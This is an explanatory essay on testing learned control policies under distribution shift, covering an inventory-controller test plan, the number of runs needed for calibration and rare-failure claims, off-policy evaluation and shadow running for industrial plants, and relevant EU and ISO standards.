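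The severity of a shift has no natural common scale. Wibowo and colleagues note that benchmark labels such as "easy" and "hard" describe particular settings and can't be compared across components or environments. *SEVI* measures how far new inputs lie from the training data, relative to the spread of that data. In a robot task with a USB cable, this distance averaged about 1.2 under familiar conditions and exceeded 8.5 under shifted ones. But it depends on the features extracted by the agent's own safety network, so it can miss changes those features don't capture. It is safer to describe severity in physical units and expected frequency, for example "deliveries three days late, which happens about once a year". Chen and colleagues partly do this by marking where measurements from a real robot fall on their severity scales.

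### A test plan for an inventory controller

Suppose a retailer wants to replace its ordering rule with an uncertainty-aware policy. The policy orders once a day, states a 90% interval for demand, and hands control back to the old rule when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The retailer could test it against four shifts:

| Shift | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average demand | +10% | +30% | +60% |
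| Daily variation in demand | × 1.25 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Delivery time | +1 day | +3 days | +7 days |
| Recorded stock that is actually missing | 1% | 4% | 10% |

These figures are only examples. The retailer should set its own from its records, using "mild" for changes that happen every year, "moderate" for the worst changes of the past decade, and "severe" for changes worse than any on record. It should also include falls in demand if surplus stock is expensive.

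*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark, separates shifts that are in place before an episode from changes that happen during it. This test uses a change during the run because it has to measure recovery. Each run lasts 90 days with a frozen policy, and the shift begins without warning on a random day between 25 and 35. A run with the same random seed and no shift serves as the control. If the retailer's forecasts normally include promotions or delivery delays, the retailer should repeat the relevant tests with the change announced.

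Testing a higher shortage cost requires no new runs unless the policy takes prices as inputs. The retailer can apply the new cost to the recorded shortages.

The comparison should include the current ordering rule, a stock-target rule tuned with equal effort, and an optimiser with the same demand information. Two further versions of the learned policy test the warnings. One has no fallback, and the other hands over control equally often but on random days, to show whether the uncertainty estimate picks better days than chance.

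For every condition, the retailer would report:

| Requirement | Measures |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Coverage and width of the daily intervals by days since the shift; forecast against actual cost over 30 days |
| Decision cost | Units short and left over; total cost; excess over the best orders in hindsight; average cost of the worst 5% of runs |
| Safety | Runs in which an essential product is out of stock for more than three days |
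| Warning and fallback | Days until the first alarm; false alarms in control runs; cost with and without the fallback |
| Recovery | Share of runs in which daily cost returns to within 10% of the control; time taken; runs that never recover |

The retailer should publish the training ranges and set the pass marks before it sees the results. It should also keep the measures separate, because a combined score could let a low average cost offset a dangerous shortage.

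### How many runs are enough

To estimate a coverage of about 90% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the retailer needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.02^2} \approx 865$$

independent outcomes. Days in the same run aren't independent, because an interval that is too low on Monday will probably be too low on Tuesday. If each run contributes m days and the misses within a run have a correlation of ρ, the required number of days grows by a factor of

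$$1 + (m-1)\rho .$$

With 30 days per run and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 6.8. The retailer then needs about 5,900 days, or 197 runs, instead of the 29 that would be enough if the days were independent. If an interval either holds or fails for the whole month, each run counts as one outcome and the retailer needs 865 runs. The retailer can estimate the correlation from a pilot test.

Showing that failures are rare requires many runs. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the probability of n runs without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 runs without a failure therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. If one run fails, the same claim requires about 4,740 runs in total. At the same confidence level, 200 runs without a failure show only that the rate is below about 1.5%.

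The retailer could do 3,000 runs each for the nominal condition and the four mild shifts, where failures should be very rare, and 200 runs for each of the other eight conditions, for a total of 16,600 runs per controller. On one machine, at the speeds Barati and Hu measured, this would take a little over three hours for the PPO policy and about six days for the slower version of the stochastic optimiser.

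With so many conditions, some results will look bad by chance. If we test a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals in 13 independent conditions with 865 outcomes each, the lowest measured coverage will average about 88.3%. Coverage of 88% in one condition is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

Testing controllers on the same simulated demand reduces the number of runs needed to compare them. If their costs are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.9 across runs, a paired comparison needs a tenth as many runs as an unpaired one. Sanoja pairs runs and reports both how often each planner wins and the average difference in cost, since a planner that wins most runs can still have a higher average cost if a few of its runs have very high costs.

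None of these figures accounts for variation between training runs. Barati and Hu trained many of their policies only once per network, so their ten seeds measure how those particular policies perform. That is enough for a company deploying one frozen policy. A company that retrains every six weeks, as Alibaba aims to do, should train several policies for the initial test and repeat a shorter version after each retraining.

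### Plants that cannot be reset

A chemical plant can't run 3,000 episodes from the same starting state, but its engineers can begin with a simulator. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) argues that simulator results can show that a method is worth trying and rule out options that have no chance of working. These results don't guarantee success on the real system, though. In the ETA heating network, the simulated saving became a small loss.

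*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of the existing controller to estimate how a new policy would perform. The classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})} .$$

Here Gᵢ is the return of run i, π is the new policy and β is the old one. Suppose the old controller chose between two settings with equal probability, and the new policy always makes the same choice in a given state. On average, only one run in 1,024 would match the new policy on all of its first ten decisions, and that run would have a weight of 1,024. The ETA policy makes 480 decisions a day, so a run would almost never match it for a full day. Many industrial controllers don't choose randomly, so there is no record of what the alternatives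 would have done.

Other methods fit a value function or a model of the plant to the records. They can use much more of the data, but the coverage gap remains. Off-policy evaluation also estimates the policy's performance only under the conditions in which the data were collected. To learn about shift, engineers can set aside the records from a cold winter or a pump failure and evaluate the policy on those separately.

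In *shadow running*, the new policy receives live measurements and records what it would do while the old controller stays in charge. Engineers can then count false alarms, find missing inputs, and check predictions of the plant's next state under the old controller's actions. They can't observe the consequences of the new policy's actions, so they can't measure its cost or tell whether its mistakes would compound. Inventory policies are easier to test because a company can replay past demand under different orders, as Alibaba does, which works unless shortages drive customers away.

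Shadow running is also slow. The ETA network would yield hundreds of predictions a day, but if its errors depend mostly on the weather, a day may provide little more than one independent outcome. Sixty such days would be enough to estimate 90% coverage only to within about 7.6 percentage points. Getting within 2 points would take almost two and a half years.

The next stage is to give the policy control for short periods within fixed limits. Randomly alternating it with the old controller would test both under similar conditions, although each period must be long enough to use up the heat that the other controller stored. Even these trials couldn't show in a reasonable time that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A separate safety system has to protect against rare accidents, and engineers can test that system without the learned policy.

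### Different costs, leaked tests and the real task

One objection to a standard test is that shortages of medicine and shoes have very different consequences. This is a good argument against a universal score, but tests can still share common measurements. If every test reports units short, units left over and hours of interruption, each company can weight these results by its own costs. Schneider and colleagues recommend stating the weights openly. Under that approach, the same data would produce different rankings for different users.

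Developers can also train on a published test. Fixed seeds let other researchers reproduce a result exactly, but they let a developer tune a policy to those particular runs. The organisers could publish the simulator and the ranges of the shifts, draw new seeds for every official test, and keep some kinds of shift secret. Training on an expected shift is legitimate, since a company would want its policy to handle late deliveries, but the result then no longer shows how the policy copes with something unfamiliar.

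A more fundamental objection, made by Vinitsky (2026) in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, is that researchers care about benchmark results only because they hope the gains will carry over to some other problem, which they rarely specify. Researchers have no agreed way to rank algorithms from these results, so they keep using PPO, which has worked on different problems for ten years. Vinitsky proposes testing on a very large number of environments with fast simulators, but concedes that they may still be poor substitutes for the problems people care about.

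The argument is strong against using a general robotics score to choose a warehouse controller. It is weaker against the retailer's test, because the retailer knows which products, prices and delivery routes the policy will face. The retailer still can't be sure that the simulator is accurate or that the chosen shifts resemble the ones that will occur.

Companies could check this by recording the test's predictions and comparing them with results after deployment. The ETA network provides one such comparison. Comparisons from many plants would show how well test results predict real savings, and therefore how much an owner should revise p after a good result.

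### Official standards

Existing rules leave most of these choices open. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It sets no sample sizes, severity levels or pass marks. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail. A safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water can count as high-risk, but an ordinary inventory controller normally would not.

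The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess whether a neural network keeps performing when its inputs change. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers the measurement of classification performance. Neither prescribes a joint test of a policy's costs, calibration, warnings and recovery over a sequence of decisions. A grid operator that followed both would still have to choose and justify its own shifts, baselines and number of runs.
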